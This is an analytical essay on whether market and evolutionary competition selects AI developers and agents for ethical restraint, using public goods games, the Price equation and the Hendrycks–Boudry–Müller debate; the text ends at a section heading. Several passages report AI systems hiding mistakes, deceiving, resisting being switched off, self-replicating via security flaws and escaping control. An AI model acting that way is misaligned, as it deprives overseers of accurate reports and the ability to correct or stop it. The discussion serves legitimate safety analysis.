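# Does competition among AI developers and AI agents select for ethical restraint?

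## What it would mean for competition to select for restraint

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, compete for customers, staff and investors. Suppose one of them has a model ready and can either release it now or spend three months on safety work while a rival releases. Waiting may prevent some harm to strangers, but it also gives the rival three months of sales, and customers who leave may not come back.

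People disagree about what happens when developers face this choice again and again. Some expect the companies that last to be trustworthy, because trust is good for business. Others expect competition to drive out any that wait. The disagreement extends to AI agents, systems that act over many steps towards a goal, because they also compete for work and users.

On November 30, 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (roughly, how well a model's behaviour fits its users' intentions and human values). *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson 2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, on "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin 2026), Amodei had said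 in October that the company held back its Mythos model for four months. Yet Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening of trading after the November announcement (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in codebreaking had spread over the same weekend. But if a delay benefits the company financially, it is not obvious that the delay is restraint.

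### The social dilemma

In a social dilemma, each party gains by taking more, but all lose if all do so. The standard example is the public goods game. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses it to study large groups of AI agents. In the game, each of *n* players has one unit and either contributes or keeps it. The contributions are multiplied by a factor *k* and divided equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. If *c* players contribute, each contributor ends with *kc/n* and each player who kept the unit ends with *kc/n* + 1.

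With four players and *k* = 2, the payoffs are:

| Other players who contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Each contributed unit becomes two, but the giver gets back only half a unit. Contributing therefore leaves the giver half a unit worse off, whatever the others do. If all four keep their unit for this reason, they end with 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by contributing.

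For developers, the contribution is the three months of safety work, and the shared return is a public that has suffered fewer accidents and trusts the industry more. The analogy is loose because Willis and colleagues' players are anonymous and see only how many others contributed in the previous round, whereas frontier developers are few and know one another by name. A lead in AI may also be worth far more than one unit.

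The payoffs support two opposite expectations. When three players contribute and one does not, each contributor gets 1.5 and the free-rider gets 2.5, so payoff-biased learning (copying whoever appears to be doing best) spreads free-riding. But a group of four contributors earns twice as much as a group of four free-riders. If whole groups compete, a group whose members share a norm of expecting one another to contribute may win.

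### What counts as ethical restraint

Ethical restraint means forgoing an available advantage because taking it would harm or wrong others. Several kinds of good behaviour look like restraint from the outside but don't meet this definition.

Some cooperation benefits the cooperator at once. If *k* is raised to 5 in the four-player game, each contributed unit returns 1.25 to the giver, so even a selfish player contributes. A developer benefits in the same way when it delays a release to repair a fault its customers would notice within a week. If investors bid up Anthropic's shares because of the delay itself, some of that delay may also be this kind of cooperation.

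Obedience under threat is also different from restraint. A sanction is a penalty that others impose on someone for breaking a norm. If every free-rider is fined 0.6 units, with *k* back at 2, someone who keeps their unit while three others contribute ends up with 1.9 units, compared with 2.0 for contributing. Everyone then contributes, but only while the fines last. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives an equivalent example for AI agents, in which one company instructs its agent not to break the law and a less responsible one instructs its agent not to get caught. Under complete surveillance, both agents would obey the law, so nobody could tell them apart.

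Loyalty to one's own group can be hard to distinguish from concern for people in general. Its harsher form, parochial altruism, combines self-sacrifice for the group with hostility to outsiders. Constantin reports that Amodei defended Anthropic's record partly by citing its refusal to serve firms under Chinese control. That refusal costs revenue, but it does not by itself show whether the motive is fear of harm to people anywhere or national loyalty.

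Nobody can inspect a company's motives directly, and it is unclear whether an AI agent has any. Observers can instead check whether restraint continues when abandoning it would bring a real advantage, when detection is unlikely, and when the people at risk are outsiders.

An actor gives something up each time it shows restraint, but a policy of restraint may make up for those losses over years by earning trust, so restraint is not a losing policy by definition. Hendrycks uses "selfish" for behaviour that spreads the actor's own traits at others' expense, whether or not the intent is selfish. A developer could wait out of concern for strangers and still grow faster because it waited.

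### What counts as selection

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants persist or are copied more than others. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of its requirements in *The Units of Selection* (1970): individuals must vary, the variants must differ in survival and reproduction, and those differences must be inherited. Lewontin explicitly allows for cultural as well as genetic inheritance.

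Selection also doesn't require scarcity. In Lewontin's example, two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and selection occurs if one divides faster than the other. The same applies in a booming market. Suppose a cautious developer and a rival start with equal sales, and the cautious developer's sales grow by 20% a year while the rival's grow by 40%. Both prosper, but after five years the cautious developer's share of their combined sales has fallen from half to under a third.

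In AI, at least four kinds of thing could meet the requirements.

| Unit | Variation | Inheritance | Unequal persistence or copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Ownership, charter, priorities of the staff | Continuity from year to year; founders who leave and take habits with them | Growth, takeover, bankruptcy |
| Company practices | Length of testing before release, outside audits, published safety rules | Imitation by rivals; staff who change employer | Adoption or abandonment |
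| Models | Internal parameters, design, training data | Further training of an old model; reuse of its design or outputs | Further development or retirement |
| Prompts and settings | Standing instructions, tools, limits on action | Copying and editing | Use by more people, or deletion |

Companies fit Lewontin's conditions least well, because those conditions describe entities that reproduce, and companies mostly just persist. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) offers a way around this by stating the conditions in terms of unequal persistence and deriving Lewontin's version as the special case of reproducing populations. On that reading, a handful of developers can undergo selection, but its effect is limited because there are not many near-copies to replace a company that fails.

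Whether a company succeeds or fails is poor evidence of whether its practices last. Rivals may adopt a safety test from a developer that later goes bankrupt, and a developer may thrive for decades after dropping a test it invented.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes development from selection in models. Training within a single run is development, like the growth of one organism. Selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages, as developers keep some, modify them or train successors from them, and abandon others. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) shows this kind of inheritance on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It traces family trees among 1.86 million models there and finds marked resemblance within families. *Task Ecologies* notes, however, that its assumptions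 suit small experimental populations better than commercial markets, where tasks and developers' aims can change during selection. People also do most of the choosing, so Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, doubt that even a ruthless market must favour selfish models, as long as intelligent planning guides it.

Prompts and settings can change fastest. A system prompt is the standing instructions an agent receives before any task, and anyone can copy and edit one in minutes. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users copy peers who earn more, adopting both their model and its attitude, "collective" or "selfish". Agents can also inherit rules from their group. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), agents propose rules in ordinary language and vote, and then all of them receive the winning rule, which influences their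 later decisions.

### Why survival does not show selection

The definition of selection requires that variants reproduce at different rates because of how they differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, a difference in rates doesn't by itself show that the variation caused it. The difference could instead result from drift, meaning change by chance.

When the population is small, chance is a serious alternative to selection as an explanation for who survives. Suppose two of four developers practise restraint, and two of the four fail for unrelated reasons. The probability that both survivors are restrained is one in six. If ten of twenty agents are restrained and ten are removed at random, the probability that only restrained agents remain is below one in 180,000. Populations of agents can therefore provide much stronger evidence of selection than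 the few frontier developers can.

Law can also make it look as though competition selects for restraint. If a statute requires every developer to test for three months and all comply, competition has no differences in testing time below that minimum to act on. A founder with a controlling vote can create the same appearance by using other income to fund a costly policy for years. The policy will last because the founder wants it to, even while it slows the company's growth.

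Copying may also introduce a bias of its own, apart from selection. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which twenty agents, all running the same Claude model with different system prompts, did arithmetic for pay over 25 rounds. In one market, wrong answers drew a fine, and reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced agents that went bankrupt. Average accuracy over ten runs rose from 37% to 94%. In a version without payments, the researchers replaced two random agents each round with reworded copies of randomly chosen prompts, and accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. Ten runs were too few to rule out chance as the cause of that second rise, but it may well mean that rewording alone tends to produce more careful prompts. The 27-point gap between the two final accuracies is therefore a safer estimate of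 what selection added than the full 57-point rise in the first market.

The same caution applies when a trait disappears. In another of their markets, agents paid for each token (a small chunk of text) they produced and owed nothing for mistakes. The market didn't charge for accuracy itself, but accuracy fell to 10% because agents that wrote less also calculated worse. An agent's restraint could disappear in the same way if it depends on lengthy checking, even if users have nothing against restraint.

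### Three claims and what would test them

The strongest claim is that agents that survive long competition will tend to show moral restraint, because cooperation and trust help them survive. The evidence for this would be that restrained variants last longer or are copied more than equally able unrestrained ones, in settings where restraint requires giving up an advantage and is hard to observe. It would count against the claim if unrestrained variants lasted just as long, or if the survivors behaved well only when inspected.

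A narrower claim is that market rivalry raises companies' safety standards. Its best-known form is the "race to the top", in which competition for staff, customers and reputation pushes developers to match one another's safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a stake in the claim, gives no names or counts, and reports only that the companies were interested in the practices, not that they adopted them. Amodei also concedes that a race to the bottom, in which each developer cuts safety to avoid falling behind, is "very real".

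A fair test of whether competition selects for restraint would track a practice that takes time or reduces revenue. The claim gains support if rivals adopt the practice before any law requires it and keep it when it delays a release. It loses support if they copy only the parts that take little time or money, or drop the practice once a competitor pulls ahead. It also loses support if a developer raises its own standards and no rivals follow, even if that developer's conduct is admirable.

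Hendrycks argues that competition favours the selfish. An agent that can break the law may seldom do so, but it has more options than an agent that never will, and it gains an advantage when those options are useful. If this is right, weakly constrained agents will gain share from strongly constrained ones of similar ability, and by more than random copying would produce. It would count against the claim if strongly constrained agents held or increased their share where breaking rules was easy and profitable.

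Hendrycks's claim and the claim that lasting agents will be moral cannot both be true of the same population under the same conditions, but they can be true of different populations. Standards can rise among companies while falling among agents. For example, developers might match one another's safety tests while their customers, copying whichever prompts earn the most, delete the instruction not to lie.

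## Arguments that evolution favours moral agents, and arguments that it favours selfish ones

The argument that the agents that survive will be moral usually starts from human history. Many people now live among millions of strangers, and every large society has moral rules. If these rules hold large groups together, AI agents that must trade and work with one another may come to need them too.

### Morality as cooperation

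The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry argues, in a theory he calls morality as cooperation, that moral rules solve recurring problems of cooperation. Hunters often come home with nothing, so a rule of sharing meat insures all of them against a bad week. Few people would plant a field if anyone could take the harvest, so farmers need a rule against theft. On this theory, people praise conduct that has helped their group work together and condemn conduct that has disrupted it. They attach no moral weight to preferences that don't affect cooperation, such as preferring tea to coffee.

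Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. A society lasts only if it solves problems of cooperation such as theft, deceit and free-riding.
2. Moral rules are the solutions to those problems.
3. AI agents that deal repeatedly with one another and with people will face the same problems.
4. Therefore AI agents in any lasting society will follow rules much like human morality.

Some who think evolution favours moral agents add that AI agents could also become moral by reasoning. For example, an agent could work out that if everyone lied, nobody would believe anyone, so lying can't work as a general rule.

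But cooperation doesn't always need morality. Two dishonest agents can trade through an escrow service, which holds the payment until the goods arrive. The rules that help a group cooperate also include loyalty and courage in war, and a band that shares its meat fairly may still raid its neighbours. The argument therefore supports restraint towards fellow members much more strongly than restraint towards outsiders.

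Hendrycks expects AI agents far more capable than people to cooperate with each other but rarely with people, just as people often cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, which have little to offer in return. Kinship wouldn't lead these agents to help people either. Biologists' usual rule is that a tendency to help relatives spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is relatedness, *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper. Between AI agents and people *r* is practically zero, so no benefit is large enough. Competition between groups can favour self-sacrifice within them, but Hendrycks notes that chimpanzees, which are generous within their own troop, are vicious towards others. He expects AI agents to see one another, rather than people, as their group.

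Hendrycks doesn't trust reasoning to protect people either. It would do so only if moral claims were true or false, reason could discover which, the true ones were good for people, and agents acted on what they knew to be right. An agent that aimed at the greatest total happiness might decide that people use too much space and energy, and replace them with happier machines.

Much of this depends on people having little left to offer AI agents. At present people own the computers, pay for the work and decide which agents to keep, so an agent's reputation with people affects whether anyone uses it. Self-interest could keep agents cooperative as long as they depend on people in these ways.

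### Norms as a cover for competition

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks that norms came from cultural selection, but draws a darker conclusion. In a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that early norms limited violence within bands of foragers by telling members to help and share, and not to hit, threaten, brag or form factions. Yet foragers mostly grew cleverer by learning to look loyal to the whole group while they plotted with allies. He adds that the area of life under the strongest selection reshapes norms in the others. For example, religions in farming societies came to support war, and early industrial societies relaxed norms that had limited the role of money. Hanson concludes that "good" behaviour tends to become a cover for "evil" forces. He puts both words in quotation marks because they are society's labels, which may not guide his own choices.

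Hanson doesn't measure any of these pressures, and historians could dispute which was strongest in each period. A reader of the post asked why psychopaths are so rare if "evil" traits are more adaptive. The objection is partly persuasive, but Hanson's successful forager isn't a psychopath, since he follows most norms in public and breaks a few in secret. AI agents under similar pressure would show more restraint when others could observe them than when they couldn't.

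Hanson worries that modern culture faces too little selection and is drifting towards habits that can't last. Strong selection doesn't alarm him, and he finds some hope in the fact that capitalists own and shape AI.

### Competition that removes what does not pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what competition might eliminate even if nobody cheats. He imagines minds that run on computers and can copy themselves. The copies multiply until each earns barely enough to pay for its own computing. Some things that make life worth living, such as play, art and friendship, use resources without earning any. Agents that spend nothing on them can afford more copies, so they take over if nobody controls the copying. Even consciousness might disappear if it used resources and turned out to be unnecessary.

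A small reproductive disadvantage would be enough to shrink a group's share of the population. Suppose half the population devotes some resources to play and art, and its members therefore make 10% fewer copies per generation than the rest do. After 20 generations, this group would make up about 11% of the population.

Play and art may have survived among humans because they gave an evolutionary advantage, for instance by impressing mates and allies. Bostrom doubts that they would still be useful in this way to minds that could prove their abilities by other means. He proposes a "singleton", a single authority at the top of the world order, which could restrict or tax agents that care only about growth.

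The argument relies heavily on uncontrolled copying, but today the people who pay for an agent's computing usually decide how many copies to run. The argument is also only indirectly about morality. Agents that care only about growth may still deal honestly if that earns them trust, so the agents that survive in Bostrom's scenario could be reliable business partners whose lives contain nothing of value.

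### The case that AI agents will become selfish

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, reduces his argument to three steps:

1. Evolution by natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour.
2. Natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development.
3. Therefore future AI agents will have selfish tendencies.

Support for the first step comes from biology. Male lions often kill cubs that other males fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made males kind to all cubs would not last long. Altruism can evolve, but Hendrycks argues that a population of only altruists is unstable, because selfish newcomers exploit it and multiply.

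For the second step, he describes how companies and armies might gradually lose control. At first they check an agent's work closely. After months without errors, they drop the checks to save money. Later they replace detailed instructions with open-ended goals, and give the agent bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Organisations that refuse to give agents this much control fall behind their rivals.

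Selection can favour traits that nobody intended. If a company has two AI systems and one is harder to switch off, that one is more likely to survive. An agent that only seems useful may also spread, because people reward answers that match their mistaken beliefs.

Hendrycks's historical evidence is the move from hand-written rules to deep learning, in which systems learn from data. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Later systems are far more versatile, but even their makers struggle to explain them. This shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more selfish, because an opaque system can still behave well.

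### The domestication reply

*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, replies that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's broad definition, which also covers breeding by people, to argue that natural selection applies to AI. He then relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody does the choosing, to argue that it produces selfishness. Dog breeding meets all of Lewontin's conditions, but it has produced the opposite of selfishness in many breeds. Breeders made these dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding.

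For Boudry and Friederich, the important question is who controls reproduction. Animals are domesticated if people decide which of them have offspring, and they "go feral" if they regain that choice. By this standard AI systems are domesticated, because people decide what to build and release. GPT-4, for example, didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. Breeders select for whatever traits they want, so they have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could develop lethal AI while fully controlling its reproduction. Obedience also differs from ethical restraint, because an agent bred for obedience will spare or cheat a stranger depending on what its owner wants.

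Competition might also push breeders towards dangerous designs. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. The security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power is now among the safest energy sources per unit of energy, although its critics predicted that competition would erode safety.

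Both industries face strict regulation, so they don't show what competition alone does. Airlines also have a special reason to prevent crashes, because their customers are on board. But an AI agent that cheats a stranger on its user's behalf may not harm that user.

### Cowen's request for a model

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen objects that Hendrycks offers no formal model, although biology and economics have many. Cowen wants a model that accounts for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, and for contracts that tie an agent's reward to its results. If agents neglected their work altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would select against bad agents. Cowen says Hendrycks puts the probability of doom above 80%, and asks how well tested a model should be before anyone announces such a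 figure.

In a crude model, whether customers' choices favour honest agents depends on the payoffs and on how often customers discover hidden mistakes. Suppose an agent that hides its mistakes earns an extra 0.2 units per job if the customer doesn't notice, and loses 2 units if the customer does. If the probability of discovery is *p*, hiding mistakes changes its expected earnings by 0.2(1 − *p*) − 2*p*. This is positive only if *p* is below about 9%, in which case customers' choices favour the agent that hides its mistakes, even though every customer wants honesty. Cowen is right that people will choose AIs that please them, but an agent may please them because it hides its faults.

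### The dispute in 2026

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the evolutionary warning in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to The Living Library's summary, *Evolvable AI*, their paper concerns systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment.

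Evolution in such an ecosystem might be very fast. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the three researchers think a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive, then find the code and add it. Bacteria do something similar when they copy resistance genes from other lineages. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that, to prevent this, the researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and "absolute and complete".

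Boudry responded in Quillette in May 2026 with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. A longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers the three researchers' specific objections to the comparison with domestic animals.

One objection is that breeders select animals for traits such as fur colour, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for intelligence, which might. Boudry replies that chess programs far outplay every grandmaster and are no harder to control than earlier ones. The comparison is weak because a chess program acts only on a chessboard, while an AI agent may have access to email, money and other computers.

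Müller and his co-authors also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model whose parameters are public. Even if its developer selects for obedience, later users may select for virality or the ability to evade filters. Boudry answers that domestication has usually involved many breeders, who took dogs, for example, in different directions. He argues that this variety makes it less likely that all AI lineages will end up selfish. He compares harmful AI products to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive, and blames the harm on human intentions rather than blind evolution.

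That may be right about the cause, but the victims suffer either way. Also, breeders select for different traits only if they want different things. If most users want profit, their separate choices could all favour the same traits.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and his co-authors say that models already behave deceptively, which makes it harder for people to tell which systems are safe. Boudry thinks that models trained on human writing produce deceitful text when the context calls for it, and that developers then retrain them to stop.

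In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued in *Reply to Boudry* that even careful breeding can fail, because people can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour and may miss a rare but catastrophic fault. If a fault appears once in 100,000 tasks, 10,000 independent tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and others in which AI systems exploited security flaws to copy themselves. They accept that evolution didn't produce this behaviour, but they think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. They want regulation before the danger is certain, because the possible outcomes include the collapse of society.

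Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, replies that precaution has downsides too, and that breeders managed for millennia by judging animals on outward traits. He also denies that models deceive in the biological sense. A moth's deceptive wing pattern spreads because it helps the moth's genes, whereas fooling people has no effect on a deployed model's future copies.

That last claim is too strong. Developers choose which models to keep and build on partly by the models' behaviour, so a model that hides a fault is more likely to have successors than one that reveals it. This can happen even if the model has no goals or interests.

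Evolution might therefore be dangerous without making anything selfish. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao titled a 2026 article *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*. Pilgrim and colleagues, who offer their simulated arithmetic market as evidence in this dispute, list Ramsey and Tao among those who warn of uncontrolled AI evolution.

### The premise still in dispute

Hendrycks, Boudry and Müller's group all accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, and that blind selection among self-copying agents would be dangerous. Boudry supports a ban on releasing such agents but thinks some will probably escape eventually. He expects a long arms race in which obedient AIs hunt feral ones, like the one between antivirus software and computer viruses. Müller's group warns that imperfect attempts at control will favour the agents best able to escape it, much as antibiotics favour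 resistant bacteria.

The two sides still dispute the premise that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development. Specifically, they disagree about whether people will keep control over which AI systems get copied. Hendrycks thinks competition is already eroding that control. Müller and his co-authors think some current research is moving towards losing it, and Boudry disagrees with both.

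In the Darwin Gödel Machine, AI agents that write software also modify their own code, and those that score well on coding tests are more likely to produce successors. Müller and his co-authors see this as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry considers it ordinary breeding because people chose the tests.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose five properties to check in such cases:

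- whether the system can create copies of itself
- whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist
- whether it has ways to generate new variants
- whether anything, such as market performance, favours some variants over others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud services

They would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computing on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. These checks would make the disagreement easier to settle, because auditors could examine a particular system for each property.

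Even if people keep control, ethical restraint depends on whether the people who choose agents want them to avoid harming outsiders. Boudry's examples of obedient dogs and safer aircraft don't show that people will want this.

### Why survival does not make a norm right

A norm's survival is a fact about what happens, so it doesn't by itself show what people or agents ought to do. Concluding that the norm is right takes a further premise, such as "whatever norms last are right". A longer record of survival can't support that premise, because it only adds more facts about what lasted.

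The premise also has consequences that few people would accept. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, so it would have been right until abolitionists began to win. Hendrycks gives the example of Nazism, which spread rapidly, both from person to person and through war, and led to the deaths of millions of the Germans it claimed to benefit. Conversely, if an honest company went bankrupt because its rivals lied, its honesty would have been wrong.

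Someone could try to close the gap by defining "right" as "helps a group cooperate", which would turn Curry's theory of where morality came from into a theory of what is right. The norms of a lasting society would then be largely right by definition. But the customers of a price-fixing cartel can agree that its rules help its members cooperate and still ask why anyone should think those rules are right.

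A norm's survival is some evidence of what it does. A rule that traders have followed for centuries probably benefits someone. It may help everyone, or it may help the richest traders at the expense of the rest. We have to look at the rule's effects to find out which, and we need some standard other than survival to judge those effects.

Hendrycks makes a similar objection to technologists who welcome AI replacing people as the next stage of evolution. The AI scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, for example, has written that humans will not remain the crown of creation and that this is acceptable. Hendrycks replies that evolution is a poor guide to what is good even for the creatures it produces. It left people with an appetite for sugar and fat that now damages their health. It also traps species in arms races that use up resources and often leave them no better off, and he thinks AIs could suffer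 in the same way.

In Overcoming Bias, Hanson gives a more defensible reason to care about survival. He argues that people can preserve things they value, such as open inquiry, only as part of a culture that can compete. His argument is about how to keep good norms alive, and it requires some other way of telling which norms are good. If truthful agents lost customers to flattering ones, people who value truth would have a reason to change what the market rewards, but not to conclude that flattery is right.

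## How competition between groups can spread costly norms

A culture may need to compete well to keep its norms alive, but Hanson's argument does not explain how a norm that disadvantages its followers can survive competition among members of that culture. The theory of cultural group selection tries to explain this. It holds that learned norms spread when groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, attract their members, or are imitated by them. The theory separates competition among the members of one group (within-group selection) from competition among whole groups (between-group selection).

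### A norm that loses in every group and still spreads

Suppose there are two groups of 100 people. Everyone earns 10 units plus 5 times the fraction of their group that is restrained, and each restrained member gives up 1 unit. People then leave copies, which may be children or imitators, in proportion to what they earn.

In group A, 80% of the members are restrained. Unrestrained members earn 10 + 5 × 0.8 = 14 units, and restrained members earn 13 because restraint uses up one unit. In group B, only 20% are restrained, so unrestrained members earn 11 and restrained members earn 10. The restrained share falls within both groups because unrestrained members leave more copies.

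But a restrained member of A still earns more than anyone in B. Group A leaves 1,320 copies, most of them restrained, and group B leaves 1,080. The share of restrained members across both groups therefore rises from 50% to 51.7%.

The result reverses if the groups start out more alike. With restrained shares of 55% and 45%, group A leaves 1,220 copies and group B leaves 1,180. A's lead is too small to offset the decline in restraint within each group, so the overall restrained share falls to 48.0%.

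| Restrained at the start (A, B) | A after one generation | B after one generation | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 20% | 78.8% | 18.5% | 51.7% |
| 55%, 45% | 53.0% | 42.9% | 48.0% |

Even in the first case, the rise doesn't last. If the two groups keep growing separately under the same rules, overall restraint peaks at about 59% after eight generations. By then group A makes up five-sixths of the population, so outgrowing B no longer raises overall restraint much, while restraint keeps falling within A. Restraint lasts only if something stops the decline within groups or keeps creating new differences between them.

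### The Price equation and the variance rule

In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that separates the two effects. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2003), in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, applies it to culture. For the two groups it can be written as:

*W* × Δ*P* = Cov(*w*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ) + E(*w*ⱼ × Δ*p*ⱼ)

Here *P* is the restrained share of the whole population, Δ*P* is its change in one generation, and *W* is average earnings. For group *j*, the restrained share is *p*ⱼ and average earnings are *w*ⱼ. The first term on the right is between-group selection, which is positive if groups with more restraint earn more. The second term is within-group selection, the average change in the restrained share inside groups, with more weight on groups that earn more.

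Let *b* be the benefit of restraint to the group (5 in the example) and *c* its cost to the restrained member (1). A group's average earnings are then 10 + (*b* − *c*)*p*ⱼ. Let *V*<sub>between</sub> be the variance of the restrained share across groups, which measures how much the groups differ. Let *V*<sub>within</sub> be the average of *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ), which measures how mixed each group is. The equation becomes:

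*W* × Δ*P* = (*b* − *c*)*V*<sub>between</sub> − *cV*<sub>within</sub>

With shares of 80% and 20%, the two variances are 0.09 and 0.16, so the right-hand side is 4 × 0.09 − 0.16 = 0.20. Dividing by average earnings of 12 gives a rise of 1.7 percentage points, as in the table.

Restraint spreads when the right-hand side is above zero. Rearranging gives a simple rule:

*V*<sub>between</sub> / (*V*<sub>between</sub> + *V*<sub>within</sub>) > *c* / *b*

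The costly norm spreads only if the between-group share of the variance exceeds the cost divided by the benefit, which is 0.2 in the example. The between-group share is 0.36 when the groups start at 80% and 20%, but only 0.01 when they start at 55% and 45%. Two equal groups averaging 50% would need to start at about 72% and 28% to reach the threshold.

The rule assumes the benefit stays inside the group. Suppose instead the same total benefit is spread evenly over both groups, as it might be if restraint meant not polluting a shared river. Everyone now gets 12.5 units, of which restrained members keep 11.5. The group with more restraint earns less on average, so both terms of the Price equation are negative. Restraint falls from 50% to 47.9%, even when restrained members start as 80% of one group and 20% of the other. Competition between groups can therefore favour restraint towards fellow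 members while working against restraint that mostly helps outsiders.

### Why norms can survive migration better than genes

Henrich shows how quickly migration can remove the differences between groups. He imagines two equal groups, one made up entirely of altruists and the other of egoists, so all the variance is initially between the groups. If they exchange 5% of their members each generation, almost all the variance is within the groups after about 40 generations. With the threshold of 0.2 from the worked example, restraint would lose its advantage after eight generations. This calculation leaves out the extra gains that egoists make by moving in among altruists.

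Genetic group selection therefore needs small groups, little migration and intense competition between groups. Henrich doubts that early humans often met these conditions, because people in many small-scale societies marry outside their own group.

Culture is different because migrants can change their habits but not their genes. One way they change is through conformity, the tendency to copy what most people do. Suppose each newcomer or young person asks three randomly chosen members of a group what they do, then follows the majority. In a group where 80% are restrained, 89.6% of the learners will become restrained, compared with 10.4% in a group where 20% are. If the two groups then exchange 5% of their members, about 86% of one and 14% of the other will be restrained, which is still a wider gap than at the start.

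Conformity also preserves the lack of restraint in the second group, and Henrich thinks it is usually weaker than payoff-biased learning. In group A, free-riders earn 14 and restrained members earn 13, so payoff-biased learning favors free-riding. If conformity were the only protection, a norm this costly would probably decline.

Sanctions can reverse the effect of payoff-biased learning. If members of group A fine each free-rider 2 units, free-riders end up with 12 and restrained members with 13, before counting the cost of imposing the fines. People who copy high earners then copy restraint. In group B, where nobody imposes fines, payoff-biased learning still spreads free-riding, so the groups become more different. The difference lasts longer if people prefer to copy successful people who share their language or dress, because they then learn mostly from their own group.

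### Who pays for the sanctions

Punishing others takes time and may provoke revenge. Members who practise restraint but leave punishment to others avoid both the effort and the risk, and still benefit from the order it brings. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) explain, punishment is therefore a public good, and members can free-ride on it just as they can on restraint.

The second problem is easier to solve than the first, because punishers have little to do once nearly everyone obeys the norm. Suppose a punisher loses 1 unit multiplied by the share of members who break the norm. The punisher then loses 0.2 units when 20% break it, but 0.01 when 1% do. A member who practises restraint loses 1 unit however many others do the same.

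Even a weak force can outweigh a cost of 0.01. If punishing brought the group the same benefit of 5, the variance rule would require a between-group share of only 0.002. Groups as similar as 55% and 45% punishers would meet that requirement. In 2003 Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Peter Richerson combined this difference in costs with competition between groups. According to Henrich, their model makes the evolution of cooperation and punishment much more plausible through culture than through genes.

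Henrich and Boyd show that conformity could also sustain restraint without competition between groups. Suppose people make mistakes 1% of the time. Punishing a free-rider is then necessary about once in 100 occasions. Punishing someone who failed to punish a free-rider is necessary about once in 10,000, and punishment at the next level up is necessary about once in a million. At some level, the disadvantage of punishing becomes so small that even weak conformity keeps people doing it. Their readiness to punish makes punishing advantageous at the level below, and so on down to ordinary restraint.

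The mathematics works, but people seem unlikely to keep track of who failed to punish whom through several levels. Henrich makes the same objection to an earlier model in which the chain of punishment never ends, calling that solution "a kind of mathematical trick".

It is also unclear how punishment gets started, since the first punishers face many offenders and have few allies. They may act together. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Boyd, Gintis and Bowles in which groups punish cheaters collectively. In *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Baum and Richerson (2025) had groups of ten students play a public goods game anonymously for ten rounds, then pass on advice or a few experienced players to the next group. A punishment worked better the more players joined in, and later groups learned to coordinate. The students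 could write messages to one another, which would help a group organise its first sanctions.

### Sanctions can stabilise any norm

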